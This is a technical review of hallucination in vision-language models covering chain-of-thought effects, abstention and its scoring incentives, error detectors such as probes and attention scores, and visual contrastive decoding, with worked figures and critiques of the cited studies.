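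They also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a false image and answers from that. To measure the clues, they calculated how much a question raises the probability of the right answer a*, compared with a prompt that contains no information:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

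For Ovis2.5, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely, assuming natural logarithms. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the average was −0.41, so the text made the right answer less likely. Mirage-like replies were still common on VQA-RAD, which Ben-Levi and colleagues take as a sign that the model was imagining a scan.

However, many VQA-RAD questions need only a yes or no, and a model could answer those from habit without representing any scan. The researchers present the two kinds as a hypothesis. Replacing the X-ray with one that calls for the opposite answer would be a more direct test, because a model that ignored the image would give the same reply to both.

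## Does step-by-step reasoning reduce errors or add them?

A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, can raise or lower accuracy. For example, a model asked which country a photographed glacier is in might first write "This is the Perito Moreno Glacier". The backbone's early layers can then process the name as if a user had typed it, which makes the answer "Argentina" more likely.

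If a model is shown Mukden Palace and begins "These yellow roofs and red walls belong to the Forbidden City", every later token depends on that sentence as well as on the photograph, so even sound reasoning from there leads to the wrong answer, "Beijing". As the text grows, the photograph also makes up a smaller share of what the model processes, because its number of visual tokens stays the same.

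### The benefit of writing the name

Venhoff and colleagues repeated their test of 14 models with a prompt to reason before answering. These are seven of the results, in per cent correct:

| Model | Picture, direct | Picture, reasoning | Name, direct | Name, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large 124B | 56 | 71 | 68 | 72 |
| Pixtral 12B | 36 | 48 | 41 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28 | 43 | 30 | 35 |
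| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 28 | 37 | 44 | 45 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 19 | 18 | 30 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | 57 | 46 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 79 | 77 | 79 |

With pictures, 13 of the 14 models improved. The exception, LLaVA-1.5 7B, dropped by one point. Its answers often became less structured, but a drop that small over 1,000 questions could also be chance. The average gain was 7.8 points with pictures and 3.9 points with names. About half of the benefit therefore does not depend on pictures, and the other half is to be expected if writing the name removes the extra step.

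Qwen2.5-VL 7B gained more than this mechanism can explain. It scored 43 per cent with pictures, while its original backbone scored 35 per cent with the names written out. Recognising an entity in a picture can't help a model more than being given its name. The later training on images may have added knowledge, or the pictures may have contained useful clues.

Research on text models partly explains why reasoning also helps when the name is already there. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, and asked mostly simple factual questions that don't need several steps. In one test, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent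 on another. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the reasoning contains. On the first set, however, accuracy fell again when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

The content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in the chance that at least one of many attempts would be right. Recalling related facts seems to make the wanted one easier to retrieve.

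### When the first step is wrong

Venhoff and colleagues counted only questions about entities that the model could name, which largely excludes the cases where reasoning does the most harm. A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model names 60 per cent of pictured entities correctly, and for those, reasoning raises accuracy from 56 to 71 per cent, as it did for Pixtral Large. For the rest, suppose that a direct answer is right 30 per cent of the time, because the general look of a building can suggest the country, but that this falls to 10 per cent once the model has written a wrong name and reasoned from it. Then overall accuracy is

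direct: 0.6 × 56 + 0.4 × 30 = 45.6%

reasoning: 0.6 × 71 + 0.4 × 10 = 46.6%

The 15-point gain shrinks to one point.

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, examined whether errors carry over from reasoning to answers. They asked R1-Onevision 7B, a model trained to reason about images, to describe photographs, then counted the invented objects in its reasoning and in its answers. The rates of invented objects in the two parts had a correlation above 0.96. Leaving aside prompt tokens, the model gave less than 4 per cent of its attention to the image while writing the answer, and the rest to its own reasoning. They conclude that the errors start in the reasoning and spread to the answer.

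The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a model that misreads the image would put the same false object in both places. Low attention to the image at the end isn't necessarily a fault if the reasoning already describes it accurately. Steps of loose association had about five times the error rate of other steps. However, GPT-5 and three human annotators decided which steps were associative, and an invented detail may itself make a step look associative.

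Gekhman and colleagues provide stronger evidence from text models. They used a search-enabled model to check every factual claim in the reasoning, and found that attempts containing a false claim were much more likely to end in a false answer. This could be because hard questions produce both kinds of error. But prioritizing attempts with no false claims in their reasoning also raised accuracy, and difficulty can't explain that improvement because the choice was among attempts at the same question.

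For images, the best evidence comes from Min and colleagues' experiment with inserted sentences. A distinctive visual detail helped only about half as much after the model had written a wrong name as it did before. Writing down a mistake seems to make it harder, but not impossible, for the model to reach the right answer.

Models recover from some mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures how often a model reaches the right answer despite a detected reasoning failure. It compares "thinking" models, trained to reason at length, with "instruct" versions, trained to follow instructions without long reasoning. On reasoning-heavy benchmarks, the thinking models recovered 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as the instruct versions. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the instruct versions recovered more often.

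A model may need to look at the image again to correct a visual mistake. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) tests whether models that re-examine an image use what it shows or repeat what they have already written. Across three pairs of models, the thinking versions used the image 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 per cent for the instruct versions. The difference was large in Qwen3-VL 32B (31.8 against 60.0 per cent) and small in Kimi-VL (52.5 against 56.9). The paper's proposed correction raised the rate by 20 to 22 percentage points in the two Qwen3-VL thinking models, so they were evidently able to use the image more than they had been.

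### Longer reasoning and the image

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models, which other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-VL, with the original versions. All eight, which had either 3 or 7 billion parameters, hallucinated more on tests of perception and gave less attention to the image. The comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the extra training, which may have damaged perception. The type of training seemed to matter, since models trained on worked examples before reinforcement learning (training by reward) did worse than those trained with reinforcement learning alone.

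Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore also varied the length of reasoning within the same model. One method was to average the internal values of long and short reasoning texts at each layer, take the difference d, and add a multiple of it to the model's values h:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α lengthens the reasoning and a negative α shortens it. Accuracy generally rose with length and then fell. Longer reasoning helped on mathematics questions, while scores on hallucination tests peaked at short or moderate lengths. Leaving the reasoning section empty lowered scores on both, so some reasoning helped even with perception, at least in models trained to reason.

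The direction d could reflect differences other than length, because the long and short texts came from responses to different questions. This is less worrying because two other ways of controlling reasoning length, a fixed token limit and the word "Wait" to prolong the reasoning, showed a similar overall pattern. But the perception tests covered only up to about 300 tokens of reasoning, while many models in 2026 write thousands, and it isn't clear that the turning point is in the same place for them.

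The decline in attention to the image also doesn't by itself show that the model is neglecting the image, because some decline is inevitable as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly over 256 visual tokens and 100 text tokens, the image would receive 72 per cent. After 2,000 more tokens of reasoning, it would receive 11 per cent. *Remember-R1* (2026) calls the decline visual forgetting and argues that later tokens follow the earlier text more than the picture. To test for neglect, an experiment would have to restore the attention and see whether the answers improved.

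Results on altered pictures are more favourable to reasoning, but the gains are small. *Vision Language Models are Biased* grouped thinking models' answers by how much reasoning came before them. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent with more reasoning and then declined. The share of answers giving the usual count kept falling, so at the longest reasoning lengths the models seem to have replaced the usual wrong number with other wrong numbers. OpenAI's o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36.1 per cent of the questions.

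Alzahrani and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on in four models, a small and a large one from each of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. With up to 16,384 tokens for reasoning, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 4.6 points when the models had to supply the number. The researchers also switched from always choosing the most probable token to sampling, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain. Warning the models that some images were altered had helped about as much, with almost no extra computation.

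### Does length cause the errors?

Long reasoning may be linked to wrong answers simply because harder questions lead to both. A model that can't make out a logo may reason for a thousand tokens and get it wrong, but it might also have been wrong after ten. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that reasoning length predicted hallucination fairly well in Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking, with a score of 0.776. This means that in a random pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer, the hallucinated one had the longer reasoning about 78 per cent of the time. Length is therefore a useful warning sign, but this doesn't imply that cutting the reasoning short would help.

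The decline in the VLMBias results has the same weakness, because the researchers sorted existing answers by length instead of controlling it. Comparing several attempts at the same question would remove the effect of question difficulty. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* is better evidence that length itself matters, because it varied the length deliberately.

*PhantomBench* (2026), a test of language models at the limits of their knowledge, also suggests that reasoning length is only part of the explanation. Reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but allowing more reasoning didn't raise the rate. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, hallucinated less at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one. However, its reasoning at the medium and high settings often ran past the token limit, which makes the settings harder to compare.

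### Faulty inference or missing knowledge?

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored. If the fact isn't stored, the model can sometimes infer it from others that are. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that hasn't stored where Oasis first played, but recalls that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club known for new bands. The model could infer the right venue from these facts, but if the inference failed, the wrong answer would look like a gap in knowledge. The researchers argue that reasoning mainly helps with recalling stored facts.

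The most widely cited evidence that inference is the larger problem comes from *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 models on seven tasks and found that a chain of thought reduced hallucination in 86.4 per cent of comparisons. That figure doesn't measure how much hallucination fell. The tasks also involved no images. They come from Med-HALT, a text benchmark with three tests of reasoning, such as rejecting a nonsensical medical question, and four of memory, such as giving the title of an article from its PubMed number.

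Physicians then examined the remaining errors and attributed 64 to 72 per cent to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The audit used 20 published hospital cases. Some included scans or microscope slides, which GPT-4o had briefly summarised, but the tasks were mostly about text: ordering events, interpreting laboratory results and suggesting diagnoses.

The choice of tasks probably raised the share of reasoning errors. A model asked to put a patient's history in order is given that history, so it needs little stored knowledge and has many chances to get the timing wrong. The physicians also often disagreed about the type of error, with agreement averaging 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, likewise advises caution about the 64 per cent figure because it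 comes from one study and dataset.

Other medical results are less favourable. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), reasoning models hallucinated in 68.7 per cent of cases and other models in 64.7 per cent, and the reasoning models more often carried an early false premise forward. This study compared different models, whereas Kim and colleagues changed the prompt given to the same models. *Med-HEAL* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on questions about hospital discharge summaries, with modest gains in models already good at reasoning.

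*HalluWorld* (2026) separates inference from knowledge more directly by testing models on artificial worlds in which the true state is known. With extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 2.8 to 1.1 per cent on questions about what it could observe, but rose from 19.7 to 24.0 per cent on questions about causes. Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern (3.7 to 1.7 and 20.1 to 25.2). Careful reading of the information supplied helps with questions about observations, but questions about causes require the model to simulate what happens next, and a longer simulation has more steps at which the model can invent something plausible.

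### Cropping and zooming while reasoning

Some models can crop or enlarge parts of a picture as they reason, which lets them take in more visual evidence after they have started. On VLMBias, these tools raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 23.18 to 25.08 per cent, but the model used them on 29.66 per cent of the questions. If the tools made no difference to the other questions, accuracy rose by about 6 points where the model used them (1.9 / 0.2966). Accuracy also kept rising as the model spent longer reasoning with tools, whereas it eventually fell with longer reasoning in text alone. The researchers didn't control reasoning time in either case.

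Models that crop images or mark regions as they reason still invent objects. In Ma, Suo and colleagues' tests, PixelReasoner 7B, which reasons with cropped images, had a CHAIR_s of 22.0 per cent, and GRIT 3B, which marks regions with boxes, had 23.8 per cent. There are no matching results with the visual steps switched off, so these scores don't show how much those steps helped. A more immediate problem for o4-mini was that it often answered without examining the image more closely, which the VLMBias researchers attribute to overconfidence.

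## Why does the model answer when it should abstain, and can the error be detected?

Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence or knowledge is insufficient. For example, a model that can't identify the palace in a photograph could abstain from naming it. Abstention would prevent many factual and faithfulness errors, but models rarely abstain unprompted. One likely reason is how developers score them.

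### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it can expect eight more correct answers, for a score of 68, and 32 false statements that lose it no marks. Under these rules, guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

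A penalty for errors changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L, then a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, one sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50 per cent requires a penalty of 1 point, 75 per cent a penalty of 3, and 90 per cent a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75 per cent, which is an error.) With a penalty of 3, each guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right loses 2.2 points on average. The model that guesses 40 times can expect to score −28 in total, while the one that abstains scores 60.

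Few tests include such a penalty. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that this scoring can rank a model higher even if it makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions in text, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. The researchers propose adding penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can decide whether to guess or abstain. When the penalty was stated, GPT-5-mini ranked above o4-mini.

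Scoring explains why errors persist, but they begin earlier, in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can learn to produce false statements even from text that contains none. A trained model gives every statement a probability, so one can use it as a classifier by treating statements above a certain probability as true. If this classifier can't separate true statements from false ones, the model will also generate false ones:

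error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here m is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random false ones, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the statements the classifier treats as true occur in the model's output and in the training text. It is usually small after pretraining. Models are prone to errors on birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, which makes |V|/|E| small, and no pattern lets a model work out a date it hasn't seen, which makes m large. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the data. If 20 per cent of birthdays occur once, a model should get at least 20 per cent of them wrong just after pretraining.

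### How much of this applies to images?

The scoring argument applies to any model, because it depends only on how the test awards marks. On WorldVQA, for example, GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.1 mainly by attempting more answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5.1 would score −34.7 and GPT-5.2 would score −38.6. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model in January 2026, would score −4.6, which is worse than abstaining on every question. The models might have abstained more if the test had stated a penalty, which is the reason for stating one.

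The pretraining argument covers only some errors about images. It applies to the name of an obscure temple, which is arbitrary, like a birthday, so a model can't work it out from the building's appearance. But a model could not have memorised the number of legs on a dog in a particular photograph. Miscounting them is closer to the errors that Kalai and colleagues attribute to a model representing a problem poorly, such as a language model miscounting the letters in a word.

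A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. A model as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro was on WorldVQA would keep answering most questions even with a 9-point penalty.

### Questions that the picture can't answer

A model should also abstain when the image lacks the necessary information, however much the model knows. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) test this with MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 questions. They took questions from MMMU and a set about long documents and made about half unanswerable, for example by masking part of a diagram, removing a page or adding a contradictory caption.

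The models almost never abstained with an ordinary prompt. The researchers then added a strongly worded instruction that spelled out the consequences of a wrong answer. They also tried having a second copy of the model check each answer, with the option of replacing it with "I don't know". These are some of the results on the 553 MMMU questions. The figures for answerable questions wrongly declined are approximate and derived from the other published rates.

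| Model and set-up | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, wrongly declined | Answerable, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 1.2% | 0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strong instruction | 41.7% | 5% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, second copy checks | 82.9% | 50% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 4.9% | 1% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5, strong instruction | 37.2% | 11% | 61.8% |
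| GPT-5, second copy checks | 61.7% | 22% | 53.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude from the jump in abstention from 1 to about 41 per cent that models have signs of uncertainty that they normally suppress. The jump alone could reflect a general readiness to refuse. The better evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined few answerable questions under the same instruction, so it could often tell them from unanswerable ones.

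The benchmark may exaggerate how well models can identify unanswerable questions when asked, because similar models helped select the questions. Two vision-language models from the same families as those tested checked each altered question, and it passed without human review only if both classified it as unanswerable. This process favours questions that such models can identify as unanswerable.

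Nearly half the questions in the benchmark are unanswerable, and the checking set-up looks much worse when that share is smaller. If only five questions in 100 were unanswerable, Claude's checker would catch about four of them but wrongly decline about 47 of the other 95. The strong instruction would catch two and wrongly decline four or five.

Models also abstained much more often for some kinds of missing information than for others. With the strong instruction and a chain of thought, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5 per cent of the questions that the researchers had rewritten to ask for unavailable information, but only 26.2 per cent when the question was unchanged and the relevant part of the picture was masked or cropped out. A partly hidden diagram still looks interpretable, and the models usually tried to interpret it. The same weakness is more extreme when a model describes an image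 that is missing entirely.

### Recognising the gap and answering anyway

Editing images to make questions unanswerable can leave traces that a probe detects. One earlier benchmark blanked out table cells, and *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) found that a probe could identify the edited tables with over 99 per cent accuracy without reading the question. He and Chen therefore used unedited photographs and removed questions whose wording hinted at whether they had an answer. This left 926 unanswerable questions from a pool of more than 30,000, and they paired these with the same number of answerable ones.

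On the 300 test questions, eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4 per cent of the unanswerable ones, and three closed models on 16.3 per cent. When the researchers instead asked whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly said no for 78.0 per cent of the unanswerable questions and the closed models for 94.9 per cent. But the open models judged only 77.2 per cent of the answerable questions to be answerable, and the closed models only 68.4 per cent. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the models saying no more often, though overall accuracy still rose from about 56 to 78 per cent in the open models and from 57 to 82 per cent in the closed ones.

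He and Chen also looked for the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions inside Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Using the "is this answerable?" prompts, they averaged the internal values at the last prompt token for each group and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Values from ordinary prompts separated the two groups along this direction with an AUROC of 90.0. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random pair from the two groups correctly, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model's internal values contained information about whether a question was answerable before it began its response, but it usually answered the unanswerable ones anyway. He and Chen suggest, but did not test, that training rewards answers with content so heavily that this information has little influence on the output.

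### Training a model to decline

To make the decision explicit, He and Chen trained the model to write a marker for "answerable" or "unanswerable" first, then its reasoning, then its reply. One part of the training widened the gap between the two markers' scores, and another made the rest of the output consistent with the chosen marker. The 3-billion-parameter model correctly chose whether to answer or abstain on 86.33 per cent of questions, up from 56.67 per cent, and its scores on three ordinary visual benchmarks changed by less than half a point.

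Most of the benefit disappeared on two older benchmarks of unanswerable questions, where the same measure rose only from 53.27 to 56.84 per cent and from 50.64 to 55.38 per cent. The model seems to have learned to recognise one benchmark's kind of unanswerable question rather than to recognise missing evidence in general.

Models can also abstain more often without recognising that evidence is missing, as Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They gave three models 900 unanswerable questions with different instructions, and also tested versions of the models trained on 10,000 such questions. The table shows how often the models refused. The last column shows how often the fine-tuned model's replies contained both a refusal and an attempted answer, using the higher of the rates with and without the instruction.

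| Model | No instruction | Told to refuse if evidence is lacking | Fine-tuned, no instruction | Fine-tuned, refused and answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 87.7% | 30.8% |
| InternVL3 8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 90.3% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 94.9% | 17.7% |

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on refusals. Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it lowered the refusal rate by about 8 percentage points in the two InternVL3 models but raised it by 15 in Qwen2.5-VL. An instruction to refuse anything that "should not be answered", which did not mention evidence, worked better on InternVL3 2B than the one that did. This suggests that some refusals came from a willingness to refuse rather than an assessment of the picture.

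Because every main test question was unanswerable, a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. Suresh and colleagues checked for this by asking each model to explain what was in 176 images, and none of the trained versions refused. Accuracy on a sample of MMMU questions also barely changed. But an open request to describe a picture is about the easiest kind to accept, so that description test doesn't show what the trained models would do with a hard but answerable question, such as one about a small sign in the background, which is where He and Chen's models wrongly said no.

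### Four signs of an error

If a model doesn't abstain, another program can try to detect likely errors and withhold those answers. The signal that takes the least compute is the probability the model gave to its own words. A common score is −log p, so "Beijing" scores 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 90 per cent and 1.6 at 20 per cent. Entropy, a related measure, is higher when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. These scores miss errors that the model gave a high probability, and they also rise when the model spreads its probability over several phrasings of a correct answer.

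Agreement between several answers is less sensitive to phrasing. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain unless the model judged its two answers consistent. This reduced errors in all four, but it also discarded some correct answers, so it would lower their scores on a benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong.

Checking whether repeated answers agree worked badly on MM-AQA's altered pictures. Madhusudhan and colleagues drew ten answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and abstained when no answer had a majority. This method declined only 17.3 per cent of the unanswerable MMMU questions and lowered accuracy on the answerable ones from 60.6 to 49.0 per cent. A model that misreads a masked diagram the same way every time will pass this check. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 caught only 5.5 per cent of the unanswerable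 MMMU questions at the best threshold, but 76.6 per cent of the unanswerable document questions.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory developed a third approach, the Prelim Attention Score, which adds up the attention a model gives to the words it has already written when it generates a new one. In *Seeing Or Guessing?* (2026), Clark explains that a high score means the model may be relying on its own text instead of the image. After "a table with plates and", for example, the model might add "fork" based on the sentence alone. The score uses values the model already calculates, so it requires little extra computation.

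Probes read the model's internal values directly. Ashok and colleagues, in their comparison of questions about named and pictured entities, trained probes on the 20th layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA to detect when the model failed to connect a picture with a fact it knew. Accuracy ranged from 92.55 per cent for landmarks, where always choosing the more common outcome would have scored 52.80, to 99.34 per cent for sums with handwritten digits, where it would have scored 81.46. The probe reached only 64.32 per cent on OK-VQA, whose questions about everyday photographs are less uniform. Always choosing the more common outcome would have scored 51.34 per cent there, and a detector based on token probability scored 60.16.

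Some detectors, such as HALP, work before the model has generated any text, which avoids generating an answer only to discard it. He and Chen's direction also uses only the prompt, as do the probes that Vo and colleagues trained to assign errors to a stage.

### Coverage and risk

A detector's accuracy doesn't show what a user gains from it. For that, researchers use two measures:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

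risk = wrong answers / questions answered

If a system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 15 of those wrong, its coverage is 60 per cent and its risk is 25 per cent. A stricter threshold for answering usually lowers both. One detector is therefore clearly better than another only if it gives more coverage at the same risk or less risk at the same coverage.

Ashok and colleagues trained a probe on three sets of questions at a time and used it, without retraining, to decide which questions to answer in a fourth. Averaging its predictions with those of the token-probability detector gave these results:

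| Test questions | Coverage, token probability → combined | Risk, token probability → combined |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 43.52% → 52.12% | 22.86% → 22.33% |
| Food | 56.78% → 60.38% | 15.85% → 15.90% |
| Landmarks | 51.92% → 53.78% | 29.42% → 29.33% |
| OK-VQA | 57.97% → 59.02% | 42.08% → 41.53% |

On average, coverage rose by 3.8 percentage points and risk fell by 0.3. The study's abstract gives these gains as 7.87 per cent and 0.9 per cent and calls them absolute, but those figures are averages of relative changes. On OK-VQA, the probe did better alone than in combination, with 66.58 per cent coverage and 39.23 per cent risk, which is the share of the answers it let through that were wrong.

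### When the prompt or the dataset changes

Detectors often do well on the data that researchers developed them with. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, examined why. They had six open models describe 5,000 photographs from the COCO collection and tested seven detectors on the objects in the captions. As a comparison, they added a detector that ignores both the image and the meaning of the text and uses only how far into the caption a word appears. These are some of the average AUROC scores:

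| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 70.3 |
| Entropy | 71.9 |
| Prelim Attention Score | 81.2 |
| Attention to the image | 81.3 |
| Position of the word | 79.7 |
| Position divided by caption length | 80.5 |

Counting the words before an object works almost as well as the best detectors because models tend to mention large, obvious objects first and invent objects later. The attention scores also depend heavily on this pattern. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object in captions by LLaVA-1.5 13B, the object's Prelim Attention Score fell. When they instead replaced those sentences with uninformative text of the same kind, which kept the object late in the caption, the score hardly changed. They attribute about 98 per cent of the fall to position.

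They then replaced each photograph with a blank grey image but kept the original caption. A detector that checks words against the image should fail here. The detectors based on token probability and entropy did, but the two attention scores kept most of their performance.

The weakness appeared when LLaVA-1.5 13B was asked to describe the smallest or least obvious things first. It invented objects much earlier in its captions, and both attention scores fell almost to chance at detecting them. Someone who wants help finding small objects in a room might give such a prompt. The drop was smaller in some other models. The attention scores still worked on a second collection of photographs with ordinary captioning prompts, because the usual order of objects was the same.

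Probes can fail when the dataset changes. The detector that He and Chen trained had an AUROC of 93.0 on their own benchmark but 57.2 and 57.7 on the two older ones, and a rival probe fell from 90.7 to 57.1 and 55.6. Ashok and colleagues' probe held up better on new questions, although three of their four datasets came from the same question-writing process.

How well these errors can be detected also depends on their kind. Chen and colleagues separated invented objects that the model would still have produced with a blank image from those that depended on the actual image. The methods that use internal values caught the first group better than token probability and entropy did, but were not consistently better at catching the second, which includes most cases where the model misread the image.

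Different signals can catch different errors, however. Combining all seven detectors with word position raised the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 13B from 83 to 89. The training and test captions both described COCO photographs, so the combined detector may also have learned the usual order of objects.

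## Which changes to training and decoding reduce errors?

Withholding a doubtful answer prevents an error but leaves the user without one. To get more right answers, developers can train the model further or change its decoding, the step that picks each token (a word or part of a word) from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a wrong token with a probability of 9 per cent will appear 9 per cent of the time.

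### Subtracting what a noisy picture suggests

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed that models rely more on prior knowledge when the image is unclear. In one example, they asked a model to name the colour of a black banana. As they added noise to the picture, the model became less likely to answer "black" and more likely to answer "yellow" or "green".

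Their method uses this effect as a correction. At each step the model scores every possible next word twice, once with the original image v and once with a noisy copy v′. The final score is

s(y) = (1 + α) · z(y | v, x) − α · z(y | v′, x)

where z is the model's raw score for the word y, x is the question and the answer so far, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α at 1, the usual setting, a word's new probability is proportional to p²/p′, where p is its probability with the original image and p′ its probability with the noisy one. Words that become more likely when the picture is unclear lose ground.

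Dividing by a very small p′ can promote an absurd word. Leng and colleagues therefore added a plausibility cut-off, which keeps only words that satisfy

p(y) ≥ β · (probability of the most likely word)

with β usually at 0.1. Here is a made-up example for the sentence "The banana is …", ignoring all other words:

| Word | Original image, p | Noisy image, p′ | p²/p′ | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
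| yellow | 50% | 80% | 0.31 | 13% |
| black | 45% | 10% | 2.03 | 87% |
| wooden | 0.5% | 0.001% | 2.50 | removed |

Greedy decoding on the original image would give "yellow", but the subtraction changes this to "black". Without the 5 per cent cut-off used here, the output would have been "wooden".

The cut-off also limits how well the method can correct factual errors. Suppose a model shown Mukden Palace gives "Beijing" a probability of 90 per cent and "Shenyang" 5 per cent. The cut-off is then 9 per cent, so "Shenyang" is removed before the subtraction can raise its ranking. Even without a cut-off, both sets of scores come from the same weights, so the method may bring out a fact that the model holds weakly but can't supply one it never learned.

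Leng and colleagues tested their method on three models and reported accuracy gains of up to 5.8 points on POPE, the yes/no test about objects. They compared it with sampling, not with greedy decoding. On the adversarial COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 78.96 to 80.88 per cent because it recognised more of the objects that were present. But its precision fell. Since half the questions concern absent objects, the reported figures imply that it wrongly said yes to 21.5 per cent of those, up from 14.8 per cent, so by that measure it hallucinated more. InstructBLIP, another of the three models, hallucinated less, with its rate of false affirmations falling from about 27 to 20 per cent.

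### A higher score from saying "yes" more often

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that most of the method's success on POPE has nothing to do with hallucination. They first removed the advantage over sampling by using greedy decoding throughout. They then built two deliberately crude controls. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on COCO images:

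| Method | Random questions: accuracy | Share of "yes" | Adversarial questions: accuracy | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 83.6% | 42.6% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 83.7% | 44.0% |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.6% | 50.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" to fewer than the correct 50 per cent of the random questions, so almost any change that makes it say "yes" more often can raise its accuracy on them. On adversarial questions about images from another collection, GQA, the model already said "yes" 54.0 per cent of the time. Contrastive decoding raised this to 63.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

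The reason appears to be that noise makes the model miss objects, rather than invent them as the method assumes. The model answered "yes" to 28.2 per cent of the random COCO questions when given only the noisy picture, compared with 39.2 per cent when given the clear one. Subtracting this tendency to answer "no" produces more "yes" answers.

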